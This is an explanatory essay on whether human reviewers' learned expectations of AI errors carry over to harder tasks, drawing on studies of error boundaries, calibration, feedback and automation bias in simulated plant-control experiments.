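# Does a reviewer's learned sense of AI errors carry over to harder tasks?

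## What it means for a sense of AI errors to transfer

People who check an AI system's work learn to expect certain mistakes and look harder where they expect them. This learned sense of AI errors is useful as long as the system keeps making the same mistakes at about the same rate. When the tasks get harder, the number and kind of mistakes may change, and the old expectations may help less or even mislead. Psychologists use the word "transfer" for carrying over what a person learned in one setting to another, and the question here is whether a reviewer's sense of AI errors transfers to harder tasks.

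A lawyer might spend half a year checking short research memos drafted by an AI system. Most of the memos are sound, and the usual fault in the rest is a citation to a case that does not exist, so the lawyer gets into the habit of looking up every case in a legal database. The firm then starts using the same system for appellate briefs on unsettled points of law. More of the briefs are wrong, and the typical fault is now that the draft omits a controlling decision. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, explains why the old habit is of little use against this fault. A lawyer can check a citation in the text against the record, but nothing in the text points to a missing authority, so the only way to find one is to redo the research. The lawyer looks up citations as carefully as before and catches nearly all the false ones, but still passes more faulty drafts.

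Much AI policy relies on human reviewers. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that such oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. But people keep giving AI systems harder tasks, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, expect users to find outputs harder to verify as models grow more capable. If a reviewer's sense of errors does not transfer, a good record on earlier tasks gives little assurance that the reviewer will catch errors in harder ones.

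### Terms

A reviewer, or overseer, is a person who decides whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. The reviewer's beliefs about where and how the system goes wrong are their error model. A good error model matches the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people learn this boundary by playing a simulated factory game.

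An AI system's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong, and its error mix is the proportions of different kinds of error among those wrong outputs. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of errors of a given kind that the reviewer catches, and calibration is how closely the reviewer's expectation of how often the AI is right matches how often it is right. A sense of AI errors transfers if the reviewer's calibration and hit rates hold up on tasks unlike those the reviewer learned on. The lawyer's hit rate for false citations did transfer, but false citations made up a smaller share of the errors in the new work.

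Research on automation supplies a few more words. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Complacency is too little checking of a system that is usually right. A person who acts on a machine's wrong recommendation makes a commission error, and one who misses a problem because the machine did not flag it makes an omission error; *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) gives both as known consequences of automation bias. (The legal paper applies the same two words to faults in the draft itself, which is a different usage.)

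### Three kinds of difficulty

"Harder" is ambiguous, because a task can be hard for people, for the AI system, or for the person who checks the result.

Human difficulty is how often people fail a task. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) rates it from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people whom the study's participants would expect to fail. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores about 35, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" into an English word scores about 97.

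Difficulty for an AI system is its own error rate on a task, and it follows human difficulty only loosely. Zhou and colleagues found that language models released up to 2023 gave fewer correct answers as human difficulty rose, so people's intuitions about difficulty partly predicted the models' errors. However, the same models also failed at very simple items while solving very demanding ones. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, compared an image classifier with people on ten photographs and found some where the classifier had low confidence and the people had medium to high confidence. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade pupils' short answers, found that how well human graders agreed on an item did not reliably predict how well language models graded it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative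 AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, call this unevenness by its common name, the "jagged frontier". Assuming that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI is called human projection, and a reviewer who does so overlooks this unevenness.

Checking difficulty is how hard it is to tell whether a given answer is right. Almost nobody can solve the anagram above, but a child can check the answer "acknowledgements" by matching its sixteen letters. Anagrams and easy additions were the only tasks on which Zhou and colleagues found a range where people received few wrong answers and rarely accepted those as correct. At the other extreme, *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on handing research to AI agents, observes that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. The checker also has to reconstruct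 the agent's reasoning before judging it, which someone who had done the work would not need to do.

Experiments with AI models as checkers allow tighter control and give some idea of how solving and checking relate. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems step by step, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models generally checked more accurately where they also solved more accurately, but the benefit of checking was largest in mathematics and logic. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant here. It found that as problems got harder, AI checkers rejected correct solutions more often, while the share of wrong solutions they caught showed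 no consistent trend. They caught a smaller share of wrong solutions when a stronger model had produced them. These experiments don't measure human reviewers, but they show that the difficulty of a problem is separate from the difficulty of spotting an error, so an experiment that varies one may not vary the other.

### What escapes review

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on the error rate, the error mix and the hit rates:

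errors that escape review = error rate × the sum over error kinds of (share of that kind × (1 − hit rate for that kind))

Simpler versions of this formula are already in use. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, writes the undetected errors in a period as *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the probability that an output is wrong and *d* the probability that a reviewer detects an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the detection probability grow with the effort a worker puts into checking, with diminishing returns. Both use one detection probability for all errors, which is too coarse for studying transfer because hit rates can differ greatly between kinds of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested automated reviewers on astrophysics papers with 177 planted errors. One of them, the Stanford Agentic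 Reviewer, caught 53% of the numerical errors and 9% of the citation errors. Its overall hit rate of 41% would be a poor guide to its performance on papers with mostly citation errors.

An example with invented figures shows how the parts combine. On easy tasks, 10% of outputs are wrong, and 80% of these errors are of kind A (such as the false citation) and 20% of kind B (such as the missing authority). On hard tasks, 30% of outputs are wrong, and 30% of these errors are of kind A and 70% of kind B. On both easy and hard tasks, the reviewer catches 90% of kind A errors and 30% of kind B errors, and never rejects a correct output.

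| Per 100 outputs | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 30 |
| Kind A: errors made / caught | 8 / 7.2 | 9 / 8.1 |
| Kind B: errors made / caught | 2 / 0.6 | 21 / 6.3 |
| Errors that escape review | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| Outputs accepted | 92.2 | 85.6 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 2.4% | 18.2% |

For the easy tasks the formula gives 0.10 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.022, and for the hard ones 0.30 × (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.156. About seven times as many errors escape, although the reviewer is as good as before at catching each kind. The higher error rate alone would have raised the result to 0.066, and the shift in mix alone to 0.052. The two effects multiply, with a factor of 3 from the rate and about 2.4 from the mix. Hit rates may also fall. If the reviewer caught only 10% of kind B on the hard tasks, the result would be 0.198.

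In the example, the overall share of errors caught drops from 78% to 48% because errors of kind B have become common. A manager who tracked only the overall share might conclude that the reviewer had become careless, and retrain the reviewer to concentrate, which would not address the cause.

The last row of the table follows from an identity that *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves for selecting AI outputs for review. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong equals the error rate, times one minus the share of errors caught, divided by one minus the share of outputs flagged. At the same overall catch rate, a much larger share of accepted outputs is therefore wrong where the error rate is higher. Flagging correct outputs raises that share further. If the reviewer also flagged one in ten correct outputs on the hard tasks, without catching any more errors, the share of accepted outputs that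 are wrong would rise from 18.2% to nearly 20%.

The reviewer sees very little of this. The errors found per 100 outputs nearly double, from 7.8 to 14.4, while the errors missed increase sevenfold. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions observe only the errors that somebody detects, and that their feedback responds to those. The same is true of a person's error model. A reviewer who learned only from their own catches on the easy tasks would put kind B at about one error in thirteen, when it is really one in five.

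### Calibration and detection

A reviewer who carries the old expectation over to the hard tasks believes that 10% of outputs are wrong when 30% are, and that about one in forty accepted outputs is faulty when more than one in six is. This is a failure of calibration, and in principle it is easy to fix by telling the reviewer the new error rate. But knowing the rate doesn't help the reviewer tell whether a particular brief is faulty. That ability is detection, which much of the literature calls discrimination or sensitivity.

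Yona and colleagues give a simple case of calibration without detection. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Detection without calibration also occurs, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes. A reviewer who gave every correct output a 99% chance of being right and every wrong one a 90% chance would separate the two perfectly but greatly overrate the wrong ones.

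Langer and colleagues propose to study reviewers with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from response bias, a person's readiness to report an error given some amount of evidence. The distinction matters for interpreting hit rates because a reviewer who hears that 30% of outputs are wrong may become more suspicious and reject more of everything. The hit rate then rises, but so do rejections of correct work, and the reviewer is no better at telling correct work from errors. Sensitivity also depends on having cues to detect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists noticing the relevant cues among the preconditions for monitoring, but when a draft omits an authority, nothing in the draft signals the omission.

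People can be poor at detecting AI errors even when they are trying. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They scored detection by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. People scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so people were not getting available information that could have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions they were also poorly calibrated, mostly through overconfidence. Longer explanations raised their confidence without improving their detection. The models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and most participants lacked expertise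 in the subjects, so the exact figures may not hold for a specialist reviewer today. But a more recent experiment, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), also suggests weak detection. On questions where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separately measures how much people lose by relying on an AI too much or too little overall and how much they lose by following it on the wrong cases. It compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often as they do but picks the best occasions for it. Whatever the ideal decision-maker still loses comes from the overall level of reliance, and the rest of the participants' loss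 comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. Applied to an earlier experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, the method attributed nearly all the loss to following the AI on the wrong cases. The participants did over-rely on the AI, but correcting their average level of trust would have gained them very little.

Calibration still matters because a reviewer's belief about the error rate also affects how much checking seems worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers an AI reviewer checking financial statements. If each lookup takes 3 minutes and each missed error loses 10 hours, checking every line saves time overall only if the error rate exceeds 4.5%. A reviewer who believed the rate was 2% would reasonably skip most of the checks, and if the true rate had risen to 10%, that mistaken belief would lower hit rates. Huang and colleagues cite studies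 in which people relied more on AI advice in harder tasks even where the AI was less accurate, and others in which checking weakened under mental load and time pressure. The error rate may therefore rise as hit rates fall, a possibility the example above leaves out because it holds hit rates fixed.

Reviewers can feel confident while missing errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt sure of their work but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a log of only accept and reject decisions doesn't distinguish properly reviewed work from rubber-stamped work. Measuring a reviewer's hit rate requires outputs whose errors are already known, and these are usually easier to assemble for easy tasks than for hard ones.

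## How reviewers learn where an AI system errs

The lawyer who looks up every citation acquired that habit in steps. The lawyer started with some expectation of how good the system would be, then discovered that a few of its drafts cited cases that did not exist. After several such discoveries, the lawyer noticed a pattern and began to check every citation. The lawyer now has an error model, which can only be as good as the steps that led to it. If nobody had discovered the false cases, the lawyer would have had no pattern to notice.

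How accurate people initially expect an AI system to be depends partly on the person. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People who generally trusted automation more expected higher accuracy before seeing any output, as did those who knew more about AI. With experience, people adjusted their expectations in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they should have according to probability theory.

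In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had 45 people listen to French sentences, read a machine translation of each, and choose which sentences a professional should retranslate. A question-answering program then used the finished text to answer a reading-comprehension question. Participants earned points when the answer was right, minus a deduction for each sentence they had sent back, and lost points when they had let a serious error through. Over 16 questions, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at sending back only the faulty sentences. People with basic French did not, and tended to send back extra sentences to avoid the penalty for missing a serious error.

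Participants learned fastest about errors they could see or hear, such as incomplete or unnatural English and mistakes due to unclear audio. They had the most trouble with errors tied to the topic, and made little use of the fact that the system translated passages about sport worse than passages about science. The groups were small (13 to 18 people), so the comparison between them is rough. Still, the result fits the lawyer's case, where a reviewer can see a false citation on the page but not a missing authority.

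### A game with a learnable error boundary

Few experiments track over time how reviewers learn where an AI system errs. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a conceptual paper, observes that research has typically treated decision-makers as static recipients of AI advice. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error. Conclusions about this learning therefore depend heavily on the factory game that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used in *Beyond Accuracy* to study how people learn an error boundary.

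In the game, objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and the player must label each one as defective or not. An AI system named Marvin recommends a label. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which supplies the correct label. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The true labels are random, so players cannot learn to recognise defective objects. The only way to earn money is to learn which objects Marvin gets wrong.

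With these payoffs, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, where *p* is the probability that Marvin is right about the object. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.8, so players should accept only when they have good reason to trust Marvin, much as a reviewer would when an error has serious consequences.

Marvin's errors followed a rule that the players did not know. In the simpler version, the rule was a single combination of two features, so Marvin might fail on every object that was both red and square. In the more complex version, the rule included two such combinations, for example red squares and small circles. The experimenters also varied how many features of each object the players could see and how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. They hired 25 online workers for each condition and gave different workers equivalent rules built from different features,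 in case some features were easier to notice.

Players earned less when the rule had two combinations instead of one, and their earnings generally fell as the number of visible features grew. But for a given number of features, they earned more when the rule had more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. Earnings are an imperfect measure of learning, because they also depend on how many objects Marvin gets right.

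Randomness in Marvin's errors mattered even more. In three conditions, Marvin erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others. The share of players making the best choice eventually rose to 100% in all three, although more randomness made learning harder. In the fourth condition, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share stayed close to 50%.

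Part of that failure may come from the payoffs. When Marvin is right about 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting one earns only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin is always right about them. Players therefore had little to gain from finding the boundary, and an unlucky loss of 16 cents could easily discourage them. But real reviewers also work with systems that sometimes fail where they are usually reliable, so the fourth condition is probably the most realistic.

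One player's choices show how the learning went. Marvin, the AI system, failed on small circles, and the player could see three features. After a loss on a small red circle, the player started to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its labels for small blue ones. After several more losses, the player was overriding Marvin on both colours. The player then made one more mistake on a small red circle, apparently realised that colour made no difference, and made the best choice every time after that. Most of the player's mistakes came before about round 45.

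So learning a rule with two features and no exceptions took dozens of examples, each with an immediate payoff. The average worker also improved with practice, but Bansal and colleagues left out the quarter of workers with the lowest scores to remove careless ones. This probably also removed some who had tried and failed to learn the rule, so the reported curves may be too favourable.

### When an update moves the errors

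A person's model of an AI's errors can go out of date when the AI changes. In their companion paper on backward compatibility, Bansal and colleagues had workers play 150 rounds and updated Marvin halfway through for three groups, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. A comparison group played on without an update. In the first updated group, the rule for Marvin's errors stayed the same. In the second, the rule became narrower, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new kinds of error. In the third, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

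Workers whose Marvin improved but made new errors earned less than workers whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn where it erred. Updates without new errors raised earnings.

The paper measures the difference with a compatibility score:

compatibility = inputs that both the old and the new system get right ÷ inputs that the old system gets right

A score of 1 means that the new system makes no errors on inputs the old one handled correctly. An example with invented figures shows why this can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the old Marvin is right about 80 of 100 objects, and a player who has learned the boundary accepts exactly those 80 and earns 320 cents. The new Marvin is right about 85 objects, but only 72 of them are among the original 80, which gives a score of 0.9. A player who still accepts the original 80 gains 288 cents from the 72 objects and loses 128 cents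 on the other 8. The player's earnings drop by half, to 160 cents, even though the new Marvin is more accurate.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, for three tasks: predicting reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The second version always performed better, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new classifier failed on 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. As a remedy, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective:

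new loss = usual loss + λ × (usual loss, counted only on examples the old system got right)

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily during training. Moderate values improved compatibility with little loss in performance, while very high compatibility reduced performance more.

A reviewer who moves to harder tasks is in a similar position to the workers whose Marvin made new errors, since the AI system now fails in places where the reviewer had learned to trust it. The comparison is limited because the compatibility score compares two systems on the same inputs, whereas harder tasks give the same system new inputs, on which it usually makes more errors overall. The workers also saw their losses immediately, and their earnings stabilised after a period of disruption. A reviewer can recover this way only if something reveals the new errors.

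### What reliable intuition requires

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that experience produces reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what turns out to be true. The person must also have a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. They agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions are often right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise ask for immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task.

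Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how they knew, but interviews about particular cases brought out the cues they were using. Share traders also get plenty of practice, but they have no valid cues to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

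People can learn from imperfect cues. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a game with valid cues because skilled players make better bets, even though they lose some. By this standard, the players in the fourth condition of the factory game could have learned the boundary, since Marvin's errors were far more common on one side of it. But they had much less practice than a poker player, and the experiment does not show whether they would have learned it with more.

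Kahneman and Klein also warn that skill can be patchy, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors can be expert at judging hard data such as accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. They can't tell from the feeling alone which of their judgments are skilled, because a mistaken intuition can feel just as convincing as a sound one. The lawyer may therefore feel equally sure that a brief and a memo are fine, even if only the judgment about the memo rests on experience.

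Klein's view is more hopeful. Recognising that a case is unusual is a mark of expertise, and some physicians are good at noticing when a patient fits no familiar diagnosis. Weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes, tend to decline questions outside their field. An experienced reviewer might similarly sense that a harder task is unfamiliar and check it more thoroughly. This would help less when a difficult brief reads just like an easy one.

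### Why hard tasks teach less

Cues become less useful when the reviewer cannot see what causes the errors. Bansal and colleagues give this as one reason why an error boundary can look random to a person. If the AI system's success depends on something hidden, it will get some cases right and others wrong even though they look identical to the reviewer. A missing authority is hidden from the lawyer, so even a regular boundary looks to the lawyer like the fourth condition of the game.

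The translation experiment offers some evidence that reviewers learn less from each example when the task is too hard for them. All participants received the same kind of feedback on the same questions, but only those with enough French learned to send back the right sentences, probably because people with basic French could not perceive the cues. However, the groups may have differed in other ways, and the experiment compared people of different ability rather than tasks of different difficulty.

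Reviewers also get worse feedback on harder tasks. On an easy task, a reviewer can usually find the right answer within minutes, as the lawyer does by looking up a case. On a hard one, the answer may come months later with a court's decision, specialists may disagree about it, or nobody may ever find out. Kahneman and Klein describe how this kind of feedback makes finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts overconfident. They get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which supports their confidence, but news of their long-term failures is too delayed, sparse and ambiguous to reduce it much.

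When reviewers do get feedback, it may be about the outcome rather than the AI system's advice. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested their memory of them in 40 trials. On each trial, the participant picked one of two pictures, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was right, and rated their trust in the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust less when the participant ignored it and answered correctly than when the final choice was also wrong.

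In that task people could always work out whether the aid had been right, because there were only two pictures. This is seldom possible in hard professional work. A lawyer can win with a brief that has a serious omission because the other side argued badly, or lose with a sound one. If lawyers judge an AI system by results, as Yang's participants partly did, they will forgive errors that happened to do no harm and may blame the system for losses it did not cause.

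A wrong pattern can also be hard to unlearn. In experiments by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), people who received explanations of an AI system's predictions changed how they weighed information. In one experiment, property professionals estimated listing prices for real German apartments. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, allowed misconceptions to persist and even accumulate. These misconceptions were about the task, not the AI system's errors, but a reviewer with only ambiguous feedback could similarly see what they expect.

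### What distorts learning on easy tasks

Even with valid cues, the order in which errors appear affects what people conclude. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Nourani, King and Ragan asked people to review 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a label said to come from an image classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Some participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, while the others knew little or nothing about it.

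Trained participants who saw the wrong labels first trusted the classifier much less on average than those who saw the correct labels first, although everyone saw the same 40 labels. Of the 28 trained participants who saw the correct labels first, 21 reported that their trust fell as the errors appeared. Of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first, only 8 reported that their trust rose when the classifier improved, and 5 reported that it fell further. One participant noticed the improvement but had already dismissed the classifier. Untrained participants trusted the classifier too much and overestimated its accuracy whichever labels they saw first, probably because they could not recognise the errors.

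Few reviewers will meet 21 errors in a row, but a run of correct outputs at the start is common because people often first try an AI system on easy tasks. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system do well early tended to understand it more accurately but also to rely on it too much.

A good AI system also gives reviewers few errors to learn from. A system that is right 90% of the time makes about 4 mistakes in 40 trials, while one that is right 70% of the time makes about 12. Yang and colleagues found that each failure moved trust more than each success did, so even a few failures affect how reliable people think a system is, though they reveal much less about where it fails. As Kelly (2023) notes, an AI system can have blind spots even when it performs as well as or better than a person overall,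 and a reviewer may need many examples to find one.

Under the invented figures from the previous section, the reviewer needs to check about 70 easy-task outputs to catch five errors of kind A (such as the false citation) and more than 800 to catch five of kind B (such as the missing authority). Most experiments avoid this problem by making errors common. More than half of the insect labels were wrong, and 11 of the 16 passages in the translation study contained an error that led to a wrong answer. People who review a system that is nearly always right will probably learn its error boundary more slowly than these participants did.

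The last distortion comes from the reviewer's own decisions. In the factory game, a player who accepts a recommendation finds out from the payoff whether Marvin was right, while a player who presses "compute" earns nothing either way. A player who trusts Marvin too much soon discovers the mistake by losing 16 cents each time Marvin is wrong, but too much suspicion can last. Suppose a player believes that Marvin fails on all small objects, when it fails only on small circles. The player computes every small square and gives up 4 cents each time, but never suffers a loss that would expose the mistake. An attentive player could compare the computed label with Marvin's, but has no financial reason to do so.

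Similarly, a participant in the translation study who sent back every doubtful sentence usually got a correct answer from the question-answering program, but could not tell from it which sentence was wrong. This may be partly why participants with basic French did not improve, since they sent back extra sentences. Neither experiment tested this effect directly by showing only some participants the outcomes of rejected outputs, so its size is unknown.

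Decisions can even create the evidence that seems to support them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He felt the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the people whose illness he predicted. A lawyer who rewrites every draft that looks suspicious does no such harm, but may take each good rewrite as proof that the original was bad.

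## What experience of automation failures teaches

People supervised machines that were usually right long before there were AI systems to review. Pilots monitor autopilots, and control room operators monitor plants that mostly run themselves. Psychologists who study this work build a simulated plant, decide when and how its automation fails, and record what the operators look at before and after the failure. Such an experiment is hard to arrange in a law firm. Some psychologists have used this method to test whether people who experience one kind of failure become more careful about the whole machine or only about that kind of failure.

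### Complacency and automation bias

Research on complacency began with people who monitor a machine, and research on automation bias began with people who take a machine's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both and concluded that the two overlap because attention is central to each. Complacency appears when a person is doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias leads to omission and commission errors, in teams as well as individuals. Both phenomena occurred in experts and beginners.

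Experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin show that experiencing automation failures changes what people check, although the change is narrow. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Taken literally, their conclusion would mean that a reviewer who has seen an AI system fail is just as likely to follow its next mistake, which the Berlin results count against.

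### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the most informative of these experiments. In it, 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and proposes steps for dealing with the fault. The operator carries out the steps and orders a repair, which works only if the diagnosis is right.

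AFIRA can fail in two ways. If it raises no alarm during a fault, an operator who waits for the alarm makes an omission error. If it names the wrong fault, an operator who follows it makes a commission error. The operators could guard against both errors by clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph, which displayed its reading for ten seconds. They also had two side tasks, recording a value every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appeared. These tasks competed for their attention, and such competition encourages complacency.

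All participants first practised finding and repairing faults by hand. When the participants started working with AFIRA, the experimenters warned them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the participants, AFIRA then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, it missed two of the ten. This second group wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so that nobody could overlook the two misses. AFIRA's diagnoses during training were always right.

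The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The experimenters excluded one participant who had not followed the instructions.

| | Only warned | Met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that AFIRA missed | 80% | 18% |
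| Overlooked the second fault that AFIRA missed | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked before a repair | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

People who had experienced missed alarms watched the plant more closely while AFIRA was silent, and most of them noticed the first fault it missed. But they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. People who made an omission error were no more likely than the rest to make a commission error, so the two kinds of error do not seem to come from general carelessness.

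Performance on the second missed fault shows how quickly people can learn. Participants who had only received a warning did almost as well on it as the trained group, apparently because they had learned from the first miss what they had not learned from the warning. This complicates the comparison for the wrong diagnosis, which came at the fourteenth fault. By then both groups had worked through two missed alarms during the test itself, so the 74% figure does not compare people who had experienced misses with people who had not. The better evidence for a narrow effect is how thoroughly people checked diagnoses during the first nine faults, when only the trained group had seen AFIRA fail. It is still striking that about three-quarters of the participants accepted AFIRA's next diagnosis after it had just failed twice.

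The groups were tiny. The percentages in the table are consistent with 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11, so one person changes a figure by nine or ten points. The difference at the first missed fault is large enough to be credible even with so few people. The study found no difference in checking diagnoses, but it could have missed a modest one.

An earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, tested the reverse case. Participants who had seen AFIRA give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning. They did not check the plant more while AFIRA was silent, a result that mirrors the first experiment but came from an exploratory analysis. A later experiment tested 45 people a week after training. Those who had trained with missed alarms showed very high automation bias when they met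 a wrong diagnosis, which again suggests that what they had learned did not carry over to wrong diagnoses.

### What narrow caution is worth

Training raised the hit rate for missed alarms and left the rate for wrong diagnoses roughly unchanged, so its benefit depends on the mix of errors. Suppose that AFIRA makes 100 errors, and that people catch them at the rates observed for the first missed fault and the wrong diagnosis. If 80 of the errors are missed alarms and 20 are wrong diagnoses, people who only received a warning let about 79 errors through, and people who trained with missed alarms let 29 through, a reduction of more than 60%. If the proportions are reversed, the figures are 75 and 63, a reduction of about 16%.

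Bahner and colleagues regard the narrowness as desirable. AFIRA's diagnoses had always been right during training, so participants had no evidence against them. Someone who distrusts only the unreliable part of a system also wastes less effort checking the rest. But the narrowness becomes a drawback when a part that used to be reliable starts to fail, so they recommend that training include failures of every function.

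The lawyer who learned to look up citations has had training somewhat like that in the reverse experiment. A false citation resembles a wrong diagnosis because the system presents something the reviewer can check. With a missing authority, as with a missed alarm, nothing prompts the reviewer to look. If lawyers behave like the Berlin students, finding false citations will make them check citations more thoroughly but won't make them search for what the draft leaves out.

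The parallel is loose, though. An alarm and a diagnosis are visibly different functions, so operators can easily trust one and doubt the other. An AI system delivers a brief as one continuous text, and a lawyer who finds a false citation may doubt all of it. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one function of a simulated plant spread to others, and Bahner and colleagues acknowledge that this result is contrary to theirs. The Berlin group also did not make the faults harder between training and test. Their experiments show what can happen when the kind of error changes, which is only part of what happens when an AI system receives harder tasks.

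### A second failure of the same kind

Experience helps more clearly when the same kind of failure returns. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on a newer version of the simulation, in which AFIRA carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. All the students had learned to diagnose the faults by hand, passed a test, and been warned to cross-check. Half then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. If they followed it, the alarm stayed red after the repair, so the feedback was quick and hard to misread. AFIRA then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

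Nine of the 44 people who had not seen a failure before followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, but a run of 20 is short compared with months of reliable service. The experiment could also have missed a real effect of the longer run, because each of the four groups had only 22 people and made between 0 and 6 errors.

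In the longer sessions, people who experienced the early failure rated AFIRA as much less trustworthy afterwards, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Throughout, they opened an average of 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for people who had not experienced a failure, and this difference did not shrink as their trust returned. An employer who asked reviewers how much they trusted an AI system would therefore learn little about how carefully they were checking it.

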